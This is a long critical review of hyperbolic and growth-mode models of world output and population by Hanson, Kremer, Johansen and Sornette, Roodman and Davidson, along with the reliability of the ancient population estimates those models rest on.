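Hanson gives an average error of 1.8% for the four exponentials, 1.7% for the CES model and 10% for the best hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. The percentages probably refer to the logarithm of world product. De Long's population figures, which come from Kremer, more than triple between 1000 BCE and the year 1. An exponential with a doubling time of 909 years only about doubles in that time, so it must miss at least one of the two dates by much more than 2%.

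The comparison with the hyperbola is also uneven. Four exponentials have eight free parameters, a size and a growth rate for each. The CES model also has eight, six for its three exponentials and two values of a, while a hyperbola has at most three. A curve with five extra parameters should fit better, and the May version contains no test of whether the improvement is larger than the extra parameters alone would produce. Hanson also noticed that the remaining errors come in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring data points are not independent, and the 54 points contain less information than 54 independent ones would.

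Hanson's own two models can be compared fairly, and they fit the data almost equally well. The CES model's total squared error is only 8.5% smaller. Hanson preferred the CES model, and his best-known forecast depends on that choice.

### A doubling time of two weeks

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that the same probability distributions govern every transition. Past speed-ups are then samples of what the next one might be. Farming doubled 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry 144 times as fast as farming, so the next doubling time would be

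6.3 years / 246 = 0.026 years, or 1.3 weeks

6.3 years / 144 = 0.044 years, or 2.3 weeks

Hanson took a third sample from biology. Over the past 550 million years, the size of the largest animal brain doubled about every 34 million years. Growth in the hunting era was roughly 150 times faster, and the same speedup would give the next growth mode a doubling time of 2.1 weeks. Hanson called the estimate "remarkably precise".

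The dates are much less precise, because there are several ways to measure how long a mode lasts. If industry multiplied world product as much as farming or hunting had, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If industry went through as many doublings as brains did, about 16, the date would be 2072. Hanson also counted how many of its own doubling times each mode spent as the largest. Farming was the largest for 6,876 years, or 7.6 of its doubling times, and a similar number of 6.3-year doublings after 2020 gives 2067. The same method gives 2075 from hunting and 2120 from brains. The sum of four exponentials gives 1963, 2032 and 2066 from the economic modes and 2162 from brains.

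Three of these ten dates had passed when he wrote, and two fall after 2100. "Within the next century" fairly describes the other five, but all ten span two hundred years.

In one example that Hanson worked out in detail, a growth mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

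Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that the same reasoning could continue to further modes. If each mode lasts nine doublings and is 144 times faster than the one before, the 2.3-week mode would last about five months, its successor one day and the next about ten minutes. These durations add up to a finite time, so the series of exponential modes would reach infinity within half a year of the next transition, even though no individual mode has a singularity.

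Hanson thought it quite unreasonable to expect an endless series of growth modes and more reasonable to ask about one more. Even a "slow" mode that doubled output every two years would last only 40 years if it ran for 20 doublings, and he expected growth to meet physical limits within a few decades at most.

### Would the method have worked before?

Hanson checked his models by refitting them to data ending in 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that world product would grow by a factor of 35 by 2000, and the actual factor was 37. The CES model predicted a factor of only 22, mainly because it put the industrial transition at 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that such models are better at estimating growth rates than dates.

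A factor of 35 against 37 is impressive, but industrialisation was more than a century old by 1900, so the models had to continue a transition already in the data. The forecast of a two-week doubling time, by contrast, concerns a transition that does not appear in the data.

Someone in 1700 with Hanson's figures for hunting and farming could have used his method to forecast the next growth mode. Dividing 909 years by 246 would have given a new doubling time of 3.7 years. Assuming that farming would last 8.9 doublings, as hunting did, would have put the start of the new mode around the year 3200. The forecast of far faster growth would have been right, although the world economy has never sustained a doubling time as short as 3.7 years. The date would have been more than a thousand years late, an error of only 1.3 farming doublings. The method therefore does better than common sense would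 have done in 1700, but this is only one trial.

Hanson later proposed testing the model on prehistory in *Testing My Growth Model*. He argued that growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago, without the sudden "creative explosion" that some archaeologists placed around 50,000 years ago. He cited new evidence of stone-tipped spears much older than expected and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of far later sites. These finds count against a sudden explosion, but a single accelerating curve would also predict gradual change. The May 2000 fit does not predict it, because with a = 2.4 most of the change from hunting to farming takes only about 2,400 years.

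### Two transitions, or three

The pattern rests on only two speed-ups, by factors of 246 and 144, or three if brain growth is included. Even if Hanson is right that one fixed distribution produces them all, so few samples cannot justify a very precise forecast. After n independent draws, the chance that the next one falls between the smallest and the largest so far is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is one third for two draws and one half for three. Even with three speed-ups, then, his assumptions make the next doubling time as likely to lie outside the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks as inside it.

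The agreement among the samples also depends on choices about data and model. The tables that Finney quoted from the March version include a mode before hunting. Its doubling time was 1.4 million years and hunting's was 130,000 years, so growth sped up by a factor of only about ten. Applied to industry, the same factor gives a new doubling time of seven months. In April, Hanson (2000) announced that he had replaced the prehistoric population figures and added brain growth. With these changes the earlier mode disappeared, which removed the sample that disagreed most with the others. Hanson had good reason to drop the old figures, which were forty-year-old guesses from a single source.

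The four-exponential model fits almost as well and gives doubling times of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years for the next growth mode. The two longest come from the 58-year mode that Hanson could not interpret. If that mode is real, the next transition might raise growth to about 20% a year, which would be extraordinary but far slower than doubling every two weeks.

Brain growth is a doubtful addition, because the largest brain on Earth is not a measure of output. Hanson acknowledged that it isn't directly comparable with the economic modes. Including it hardly changes the predicted speed, but it does change the predicted date. If we count doublings of world product in the CES model, both economic samples give transition dates that have already passed, and only the sample with brain growth gives a future one.

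### The missing six-year doubling

No one has yet observed the world economy steadily doubling every 6.3 years. Hanson estimated the actual doubling time at about 15 years and attributed the difference to the slow transition, with the economy only about halfway to the full industrial growth rate. Finney thought 15 or even 58 years more reasonable. On the fitted curve, growth does not reach 90% of the full industrial rate until about 2230, so output would still be taking ten years to double if a new mode began in 2067.

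Growth since 1980 has not followed that curve. With the fitted values, world product should have grown by about 5% a year between 1980 and 2023, or roughly ninefold. Hanson reports in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* that the economy has doubled every 24 years on average since 1980, a pace at which it would have grown about 3.5 times. De Long's series includes an allowance for better products, which would close part of the gap. That allowance multiplies growth since 1800 by four, but this adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year. Hanson's average since 1961 is a doubling every 20 years, so growth has slowed since 1980, whereas in the CES model it should still be rising.

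If the next speed-up is assumed to match the one from farming to industry, an error in the industrial doubling time affects the forecast twice. The farming economy doubled every 909 years, so an industrial economy that doubles every T years grows 909/T times faster. The next doubling time is T divided by that ratio, or T²/909.

| Industrial doubling time | Next mode, with farming's speed-up over hunting | Next mode, with industry's speed-up over farming |
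|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years (CES fit) | 1.3 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 15 years (Hanson's figure in 2000) | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| 24 years (average since 1980) | 5 weeks | 7.6 months |

Even the slowest of these would be unprecedented in economic history. Past modes, if they are evidence at all, suggest a very large jump, but the estimate of two weeks depends on a rate of industrial growth that looks less likely now than it did in 2000.

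### Why modes might arrive when they do

Hanson suggests that a growth mode may need a minimum scale, which would explain why faster growth did not start earlier. Farming may have been impractical until hunters lived close enough together, and industry until there were enough farmers. In a variant, people in a larger economy make more attempts to find a new mode, so they tend to succeed when the economy reaches around a certain size. Most inventions, including writing and the steam engine, only sustain an existing mode.

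A minimum scale can explain why industry could only come after farming, but not why each threshold should be a few hundred times higher than the last, or why each new mode should be a hundred or more times faster. Industry has already multiplied world product more than 500 times, compared with about 480 times for hunting and 190 for farming, which makes a rule of equal steps somewhat doubtful. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky similarly finds no very strong reason to expect a pattern in the modes' timing or speed, but he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if there is one.

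The idea also fits poorly with the equations, which have no thresholds. As Roodman notes, the sum of exponentials implies that the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors. The farming term made up half the output of roughly five million people in 4700 BCE. Traced back from there, it falls below the output of one person around 23,000 BCE, so it cannot describe anything real before then. Hanson's formula describes the changeovers, but the theory of why they happen remains a separate conjecture.

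### How the forecast changed

In March 2000, Hanson told a mailing list in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* that he had more or less predicted a "singularity" in the next century. By the last version of the paper he was more careful. Its abstract, reproduced in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, states that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days. His later statements vary in both date and speed:

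| Date of statement | Next transition | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | within about 50 years | one month to four years |
| May 2000 | within the next century | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| 2004 | within about 70 years | 7 to 16 days |
| 2008 | overdue, or around 2075 | a week to a month |
| 2023 | in the next few centuries | a few months or less |

Hanson's 2004 forecast comes from his essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list. He suggested that the cause could be machines able to do almost everything people do, because about 70% of world income pays for human labour, while land and energy take only a small share of spending. He had already built a separate model of an economy with such machines.

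Finney asked how this fitted with another of Hanson's papers, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), which argued that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as useful as the computer. That paper put a switch to fast growth roughly a century and a half away. In the month it came out, Hanson also predicted a transition within about 50 years, so his two methods gave dates about a century apart.

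*Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, forecasts a doubling time of a week to a month for the next growth mode, but this range doesn't follow from the article's own figures. Dividing the observed doubling time of 15 years by a speed-up of 60 to 250 times gives three weeks to three months. The printed range roughly matches the old doubling time of 6.3 years. The article opens with Hanson expecting a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, he called this opening a bit too bold and quoted his last draft, which said only that such a change "may" come.

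By 2023 Hanson had made his forecast much looser. In *AI Risk Again* he expected a transition lasting about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, most likely caused by artificial intelligence, and thought a still faster growth mode might follow a year or two later. A reader of *Testing My Growth Model* had already complained that even "within a century or so" was a weak prediction, because most people would die before they could check it.

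*How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, from about the end of 2023, makes the next growth mode depend on human-level AI arriving before the economy has declined too far, a deadline Hanson thought would be "quite a challenge" to meet. Like Jones, he expects innovation to run down as population shrinks, though he ties innovation to the size of the economy. If the economy peaks in about 30 years and then halves every 60, its total output after the peak will equal what 43 more years of growth at the recent pace would have produced. Without such AI, innovation would stop at roughly the level that steady growth would have reached by 2097, and would not resume until fertility had recovered, perhaps centuries later.

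## Later fits to world output and the dates they give

Other researchers kept the single accelerating curve that Hanson had abandoned and tried to fix it by adding regular waves or random shocks.

### Waves that speed up

Johansen and Sornette studied world population since the year 0, De Long's estimates of world output, and six stock-market indices, including a version of the Dow Jones that begins in 1790. A plain power law fitted to population put the singularity in 2078. But population had strayed from the curve in both directions, and they suspected that these departures followed a pattern. They therefore added a wave:

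N = A + (t₀ − t)^z × [B + C·cos(ω·ln(t₀ − t) + ψ)]

The first part is a power law with exponent z. The cosine depends on the logarithm of the time left until t₀, so the waves get shorter as t₀ approaches. With the fitted ω of about 6, each wave lasts a little over a third as long as the one before.

Adding the wave cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size and moved the singularity to 2056, though a second solution put it in 2079. Johansen and Sornette then refitted the equation with points added or removed at either end of the series, and settled on 2052, give or take ten years. Seven of the eight versions were compatible with one another. The exception was the series that stopped in 1970, so someone using the method that year would have obtained a different date. The equation has seven adjustable constants, so a close fit to a short series is unremarkable.

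Johansen and Sornette were more impressed that population, output and share prices all gave similar dates. But they did not estimate the date for output. They tried 2040, 2050 and 2060, and all three fitted satisfactorily. They also applied the power law to the logarithm of output and share prices, which makes it a different curve from the one for population. They got 2053 for the Dow, using a still more elaborate equation. That fit had the index reaching 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, but the Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024.

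They expected an abrupt change of regime around 2052 and took the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as its beginning. They thought something like the friction that stops a spinning coin was rounding off the population curve. On this reading, both acceleration and slowdown support the theory, so it is hard to see what could refute it before the 2050s. The equation gives no reason to prefer any of their scenarios for the new regime. These range from a severe recession on a dying planet, with the rich behind fortress walls, to a society that values knowledge over material wealth. They also imagined people colonising other planets and starting a new acceleration, with its own singularity centuries later.

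### Adding chance to the curve

Roodman assembled 36 estimates of world product. They run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is 4 million people at $400 each in 1990 dollars, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He preferred to leave out earlier dates, partly because the figures for them are so conjectural and partly because language, which he dates to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, probably changed how ideas spread.

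Many earlier fits treated history as a smooth curve plus errors, so they modeled the Black Death as a temporary deviation that didn't affect later growth. But under hyperbolic growth, a plague slows all later growth and delays the singularity. Kremer's regression partly allows for this because it predicts growth in each period from the actual population at the start of that period. It still ignores how a shock early in a period changes growth during the rest of it, which matters when some periods last ten years and others thousands.

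Roodman therefore used a stochastic differential equation, a tool that economists use to value financial options. In his version, output changes from moment to moment for three reasons. People reinvest some of it, and the reinvestment has a more than proportional effect in a larger economy. Some productive capacity wears out at a constant rate. Finally, a random shock pushes output up or down. With Y for world product, and c and s as in the general hyperbolic equation, this becomes

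dY = (cY^(1+s) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+s)) dW

The first bracket contains reinvestment and wear, and δ is negative if capacity wears out. The term dW is a random draw with mean zero, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Without shocks or wear, the equation reduces to dY/dt = cY^(1+s).

One can run this equation forward many times from the same starting point, with different shocks each time. Roodman's account for Coefficient Giving describes twenty such runs. In one, the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it has still not exploded by 5000 CE. Such runs give a probability distribution for output at any date, so one can judge whether an actual figure differs from the expected one by more than chance would explain. The method is also more precise than Kremer's. When Roodman applied it to simulated histories whose exponent he knew, the estimates scattered by 0.05, compared with 0.136 for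 Kremer's method.

### An exponent of 0.55 and a date of 2047

Roodman estimated s at 0.55 for the actual series, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time output grows about 3.5-fold. A single exponential, in which the growth rate does not depend on the size of the economy, fits the whole period far worse. That comparison does not test Hanson's sequence of exponentials.

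In Roodman's model, starting from output in 2019, the chance of never reaching a singularity is less than 1 in 10^69, although he had hoped that randomness would make one possible but not inevitable. The median date is 2047, with a 95% margin of 16 years either way. That margin covers only imprecision in the estimated constants, not the possibility that the equation is wrong.

Other choices of data give different dates:

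| Data | Exponent s | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| World product from 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 (Roodman's preference) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| The preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
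| World population from 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.56 | 2175 |

In the preferred series, extending the data from 2000 to 2019 moved the projected singularity 16 years later, from 2031 to 2047. The date was 31 years after the end of the data in the first fit and 28 years after it in the second. Roodman posted the paper to a preprint server in May 2026, but the text dates from June 2020 and the data end in 2019, so 2047 is not a new estimate.

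Fitted to the longest series, with yearly figures for the modern period, the model gives an economy starting a million years ago a 98% chance of never taking off. Either human history was a fluke or, as Roodman thinks more likely, one equation with fixed constants is too simple for the whole period.

### Which periods the equation misses

Roodman fitted the model only to the data before each date and simulated what would come next, to see which periods broke with the past. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations based on data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit included the fast growth before it. The four figures from 1990 to 2019 were all low compared with the simulations. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, so these streaks are evidence against it.

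The preferred fit to the whole series shows the same pattern. For each period, the table compares the growth rate that the fit's constants imply for output at the start with the average rate that followed.

| Period | Growth implied by starting output, per year | Actual growth, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1700 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.6% |
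| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Implied growth rises in every row because output rises, but actual growth peaked in the 1960s and then fell. By 2019 the implied rate was about 7%, twice the actual rate of 3.5%. The higher rate makes the projected singularity much earlier. Starting from the actual rate and keeping the exponent at 0.55 moves it to the 2070s.

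The model also makes recent slow growth look less surprising than it should, because its random shocks to growth get larger as the economy grows. Roodman chose this form for the random term because it made the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misjudge how random history was. At 2019 output, the fitted constants give yearly growth a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, but in Roodman's data yearly growth has stayed between about −1% and 7% since 1950. With shocks as large as the model allows, even a decade of growth at little more than half the implied rate could be due to chance.

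### Roodman's view of the infinity

Roodman does not expect infinite output, but he thinks the result is meaningful, mainly because the curve follows from standard growth theory once every input depends on output. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so in the next generation each input rises from two units to six and output reaches 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation.

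Robert Solow's model avoids this by having labour and technology grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Roodman thinks such models produce steady growth only because economists assume it. In Roodman's own model, as in Kremer's, growth can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. He makes the technological gain from a given amount of spending proportional to a power of the existing level of technology. In his example economy, a state of constant output is unstable unless the exponent is below −9, and US data since 1930 imply about −3. However, population in this economy still depends on output.

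He argues that the infinity shows the equation leaves out factors that become important when growth is very fast. One is the time innovations take to spread, though such delays would only postpone the explosion. Another is how much people save and invest, which the model keeps nearly fixed but which would change. The third is the physical environment, since production needs energy and natural resources.

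Roodman explored the last of these by simulating an economy in which production uses up resources that slowly replenish themselves. At first the replenishment brings the takeoff forward by about a thousand years. Then the rapid growth exhausts the resources, and output collapses to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, not least because people could respond by switching to cleaner energy. The simulation shows that a model of accelerating growth need not end in infinity, so the infinity in simpler versions is not a sufficient reason to reject all such models.

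Roodman concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It might explode, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse, or do one after the other. This claim is much weaker than a prediction that the economy will explode in 2047, and the evidence supports it better. But the collapse comes from a simulation with constants that Roodman chose for illustration, not from the historical fit.

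### Davidson's objection

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson used the model to estimate when world product would first grow by more than 30% in a year. The median is 2043, and the central 80% of outcomes run from 2034 to 2065. In Roodman's data, growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. Each tenfold rise took much less time than the one before, so the next, to 30%, seems due within decades.

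Davidson does not accept the forecast as it stands, because growth in output per head in the leading economies has not sped up since 1900. He attributes the model's failure to its use of one equation for the periods both before and after the demographic transition. Roodman's single-variable equation condenses a model in which more output leads to more people, which stopped being true in developed countries around 1880. Without that link, the remaining feedback through capital and technology is too weak to accelerate growth, at least with realistic constants.

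This explains the misses of recent decades better than a run of bad luck. But as Roodman notes, economists have no equally simple explanation for steady growth. Jones's theory relies on a steadily growing population, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while economic growth per head stayed fairly steady. Davidson gives population-based theories about a 75% chance of explaining modern growth and infers that growth will slow as population growth does. He and Roodman agree that a century of steady growth is weak evidence for another one.

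The forecast of explosive growth could still come true if something else took over the role of population. Davidson suggests AI that can replace people in both production and research, because more output could then pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Johansen and Sornette had already shown that a singularity does not require a growing population. In one of their examples, population is constant and technology improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × K^β, where A is existing technology and K is capital. If savings add to capital, technology and capital can reach infinity together whenever φ + β is greater than 1, even though φ alone is below 1.

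In that case the date would depend on when such AI arrives, and estimates of output since 10,000 BCE contain no information about that. The exponent of 0.55 might also not apply, because it measures how fast growth rose when each new contributor of ideas took about two decades to raise, and AI systems would multiply at a different speed.

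## How reliable the ancient figures are and which curves they allow

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman fitted different equations to much the same numbers. For dates between 10,000 BCE and 1920, Kremer relied mainly on the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). De Long used Kremer's series, and Hanson took most of his from De Long. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable* (Jones 1999) also used Kremer's figures. Roodman's series starts from the same 4 million people in 10,000 BCE.

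The atlas's figures persist in newer databases. Our World in Data's *Population* (2024) uses HYDE, a database of past population and land use, for the years before 1800. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, compared the main series and found HYDE essentially identical to the atlas before the mid-twentieth century. An error in the atlas can therefore affect nearly every model of long-run growth.

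### Sources of the population figures

McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote historical atlases for general readers. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Guinnane (2021) worked out how McEvedy and Jones had filled gaps in the population records. Sometimes they worked backwards from a country's first census. This can work well where records of births and deaths survive, but for most countries they don't. Elsewhere they chose a round percentage for growth, copied the growth rate of a similar country, or judged how many people the local economy could feed. They gave Afghanistan half the population of Iran at every date before 1900. Their figures for Burma begin in 400 BCE, although they had no data older than a count of houses from 1783.

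Guinnane concludes that for most countries the figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones openly acknowledged this about their own figures.

The world totals have a more serious flaw for anyone testing a growth curve, because McEvedy and Jones had a curve in mind when they chose them. They defended a low figure for the year 1 by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone accepted. In their estimates, the population grows by 56% over the next thousand years, from 170 million to 265 million. Other estimates in a U.S. Census Bureau table show little or no growth over the same period. The demographer Jean-Noël Biraben estimated 255 million people in the year 1 and 254 million in the year 1000, and the United Nations estimated 300 million and 310 million. Most of that millennium's growth in the series that Kremer and Hanson used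 may therefore come from the curve that McEvedy and Jones assumed.

De Long wrote that it hardly mattered which authority's population estimates he used, since nearly all of them were close together, but he added that this did not make them correct. Compilers often started from one another's figures, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Biraben admitted that he collected published numbers, then "drew a curve through these figures and extended it into the past". *Historical Population Estimates* (Caldwell and Schindlmayr, 2002) traces the consensus on population since 1650 largely to Walter Willcox, who wanted to show that European expansion had affected the whole world. The similar slopes Kremer obtained from other population series are therefore a poor check on his result.

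Random errors would tend to hide an effect of population on growth, but Guinnane shows that the atlas's errors are not random. McEvedy and Jones rounded small populations to the nearest 100,000 and large ones to the nearest 5 million, so the error rises with population. Their figures for Portugal imply growth of 39% in the fifteenth century, but rounding alone means the true growth could be anywhere from under 20% to about 60%. Copying also spreads errors between countries, so a mistake about Iran is repeated for Afghanistan instead of cancelling out.

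Some economists have added more copied data by splitting the atlas's regions into modern countries and giving each country its region's growth rate. Guinnane reran a well-known study that credited the potato with raising population in the Old World. When he dropped the African countries created this way, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Ashraf and Galor also used the atlas, and about three quarters of their countries in the Western Hemisphere have data copied in this way. If McEvedy and Jones inferred dense populations from productive farming, the link between technology and density that Ashraf and Galor found is partly built into the data.

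Guinnane mainly criticises studies that compare countries. The world total doesn't depend on how a region is divided, and some errors in the figures for individual countries cancel out. But HYDE's compilers, relying partly on their own judgement, put the uncertainty in world population at 25% in 1700, 75% in the year 1 and 95% in 10,000 BCE.

Estimates for earlier dates are even less reliable. Kremer took his from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey, while McEvedy and Jones partly relied on how densely gorillas live today. Hanson replaced Deevey's figures with genetic estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. However, genetic diversity mainly reflects effective population size, which can be far smaller than the number of people alive. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* pointed out that this effective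 size can even fall while the total population rises, for example when one tribe wipes out another and then multiplies.

### World output calculated from population

No one recorded world output before modern times. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, De Long (1998) calculated it by multiplying population by estimated income per head. He had Angus Maddison's income estimates from 1820 onwards. Between 1820 and the Second World War, population grew faster when people were richer, and each extra percentage point of yearly growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. De Long assumed that this relation had always held and used it to infer earlier incomes from population growth.

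Leaving out his allowance for new kinds of goods, the rule for early dates is roughly

income per head = $340 + $1,165 × population growth in % a year

in 1990 dollars. Population doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, which is growth of 0.07% a year. That adds about $80 and gives an income of $420.

Every figure for output before 1820 therefore comes from the population series. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, population doubles 6.7 times and output 7.3 times. Even the extra 0.6 of a doubling comes from applying the formula to population figures. The method also produces odd results, such as a 9% fall in output between 1000 and 1300, while population rises by 36%. Output falls because population had stopped growing by 1300, and the formula treats this as a sign of poverty.

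De Long's reasoning was better than he suggested when he wrote, in the 2014 reprint for Equitable Growth, that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air". Well-fed populations without modern medicine can double in a generation, as European settlers in the Americas did. Between 5000 BCE and 1345, world population grew by only 0.07% a year, so most people must have lived close to subsistence. Skeletons provide independent evidence for this, since men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 inches today, and heights show no consistent trend between the invention of farming and industrialisation.

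If income per head was low and flat, output and population follow the same curve, so a fit to one cannot confirm a fit to the other. Johansen and Sornette's compatible dates and Roodman's nearly equal exponents for population and output are weak confirmation because the population and output series rest largely on the same numbers before 1820.

### Steady acceleration or separate jumps

Garfinkel compared two accounts of past growth. In one, growth has been speeding up since the first farmers, with the Industrial Revolution as the latest stage. In the other, growth was slow for thousands of years without clearly speeding up, then jumped around the Industrial Revolution, when some barrier to growth was removed or a new feedback loop began. In this second account, growth may also have jumped earlier, when farming began. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative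 paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

He also estimated the exponent s from population figures. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 1700, he put it between about −0.2 and 0.5, which includes plain exponential growth. The estimate became clearly positive only when he extended the data to around 1750. When he gave long periods more weight, it was above zero for most end dates, but mainly because of one period, 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that period, the result again depended on the Industrial Revolution.

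Including the industrial era doesn't settle whether growth was hyperbolic, because a single jump in the growth rate also produces a positive exponent. Suppose population did not grow at all before 1700 and grew by 2% a year afterwards. The years with faster growth would also be the years with larger populations, so the regression would show growth rising with population.

Roodman replied that this understates Kremer's work, since Kremer had also checked whether the errors around his line looked random. Roodman complained that most participants in the debate, including Garfinkel, never specified how large or how random the errors should be. Without that, anyone can make any curve fit by calling the gaps noise. Garfinkel agreed but thought the data were too poor for better statistics to help much.

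Archaeology offers evidence that doesn't depend on the atlas. Researchers count radiocarbon-dated remains, such as bones and charcoal, on the assumption that more people leave more behind. Garfinkel found that most regional series show short bursts of growth, often attributed to intensive farming, followed by long periods of stagnation or decline. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distrusted these counts because people who change their way of life also change what they leave behind. He also noted that the bursts come at different dates and that accelerating growth with random disturbances could produce similar ones. Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon data are useless for this question.

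Christiano also argued that steady acceleration should be preferred when the data are poor because it is simpler than three exponentials, which have more adjustable numbers. He added that three exponentials fit badly the period since 1500, which has the most reliable data. Garfinkel answered that estimates of world population remained partly guesswork long after 1500, and that the period is a poor guide to the normal course of growth because potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the Old World a one-time boost.

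Garfinkel gave more weight to history. China had perhaps 30 times as many people as Britain, but nearly all the key inventions of the Industrial Revolution came from Britain and its neighbours. Farming societies got most of their energy from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, and coal removed the limit this set on their energy supply. He also listed changes in schooling, transport, finance and attitudes to progress. Christiano objected that needing so many changes makes a sudden jump less likely, unless something caused them all to happen together. Garfinkel pointed to the economic historian Robert Allen, who links several of them by arguing that trade raised English wages, and that high wages combined with cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing.

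Allen's account plausibly explains a jump in Britain. It explains less about the world total, because a smaller, faster-growing economy takes a long time to affect that total noticeably. Christiano and Newberry disagreed less about farming. Christiano accepted that growth could change abruptly once people produced more food than they found. Newberry cites archaeological evidence that birth rates rose sharply after farming began. But he also reads the HYDE figures as flat before 10,000 BCE, when the series has only just begun, so he is extrapolating that part of the pattern.

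### Testing two curves on six dates

The lowest and highest estimates in the U.S. Census Bureau table show how little separates the two accounts. The growth ranges below pair the lowest estimate at one date with the highest at the other. One test curve grows by 0.05% a year until 1700 and 0.6% a year afterwards. The other accelerates throughout, with s = 0.5:

N = 269 trillion/(2280 − t)²

| Date | Published estimates, millions | Yearly growth to next date | Two fixed rates, millions | Accelerating curve, millions |
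|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1–10 | −0.01% to 0.06% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5000 BCE | 5–20 | 0.04% to 0.09% | 19 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 170–400 | 0.004% to 0.08% | 238 | 52 |
| 1500 | 425–540 | 0.06% to 0.33% | 502 | 442 |
| 1750 | 629–961 | 0.46% to 0.70% | 750 | 958 |
| 1950 | 2,400–2,558 | | 2,489 | 2,470 |

The growth ranges for the three periods before 1500 overlap, so growth could have risen, fallen or stayed at about 0.05% a year for more than eleven thousand years.

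The two-rate curve passes through all six ranges, and the accelerating curve passes through all but the range for the year 1. It gives a world population of 52 million for that year, although a Chinese census of the year 2 counted nearly 60 million people in China alone. Random shocks could explain this gap, but they would have to be large. Even with a starting population of 170 million in the year 1, the same equation reaches infinity around 1260, so plagues and collapsing empires would have had to hold growth back for centuries.

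This is some evidence for a jump, but not much. The two-rate curve has four adjustable numbers (a starting population, two growth rates and the date of the change) and the accelerating curve has three, a difference that matters with only six dates. The choice of dates matters too. The table's only estimate for 1000 BCE is the atlas's 50 million, and both curves miss it badly, with the two-rate curve giving 144 million and the accelerating one 25 million.

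Christiano used a similar calculation to show how much depends on the population estimate for the year 1. If population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would mean a 13,000-fold increase, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, a constant rate implies roughly a hundredfold increase over the same ten thousand years, which is quite possible. He conceded that the estimate for the year 1 could easily be wrong by enough to change which case is right.

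Population grew far more slowly in ancient times than it does now, and no plausible error in the ancient figures could change that. If only 100,000 people had been alive in 10,000 BCE and as many as 400 million in the year 1, growth between those dates would still have averaged less than 0.1% a year. The rate today is about 0.8%, even after a long decline.

The data cannot support a particular exponent or singularity date. The accelerating curve in the table reaches its singularity in 2280, more than 250 years after von Foerster's, and its exponent is about half his. Kremer found that growth rose in proportion to population, and Roodman gave a narrow margin around 0.55, but neither allowed for the possibility that the compilers chose some of the figures to fit a curve.

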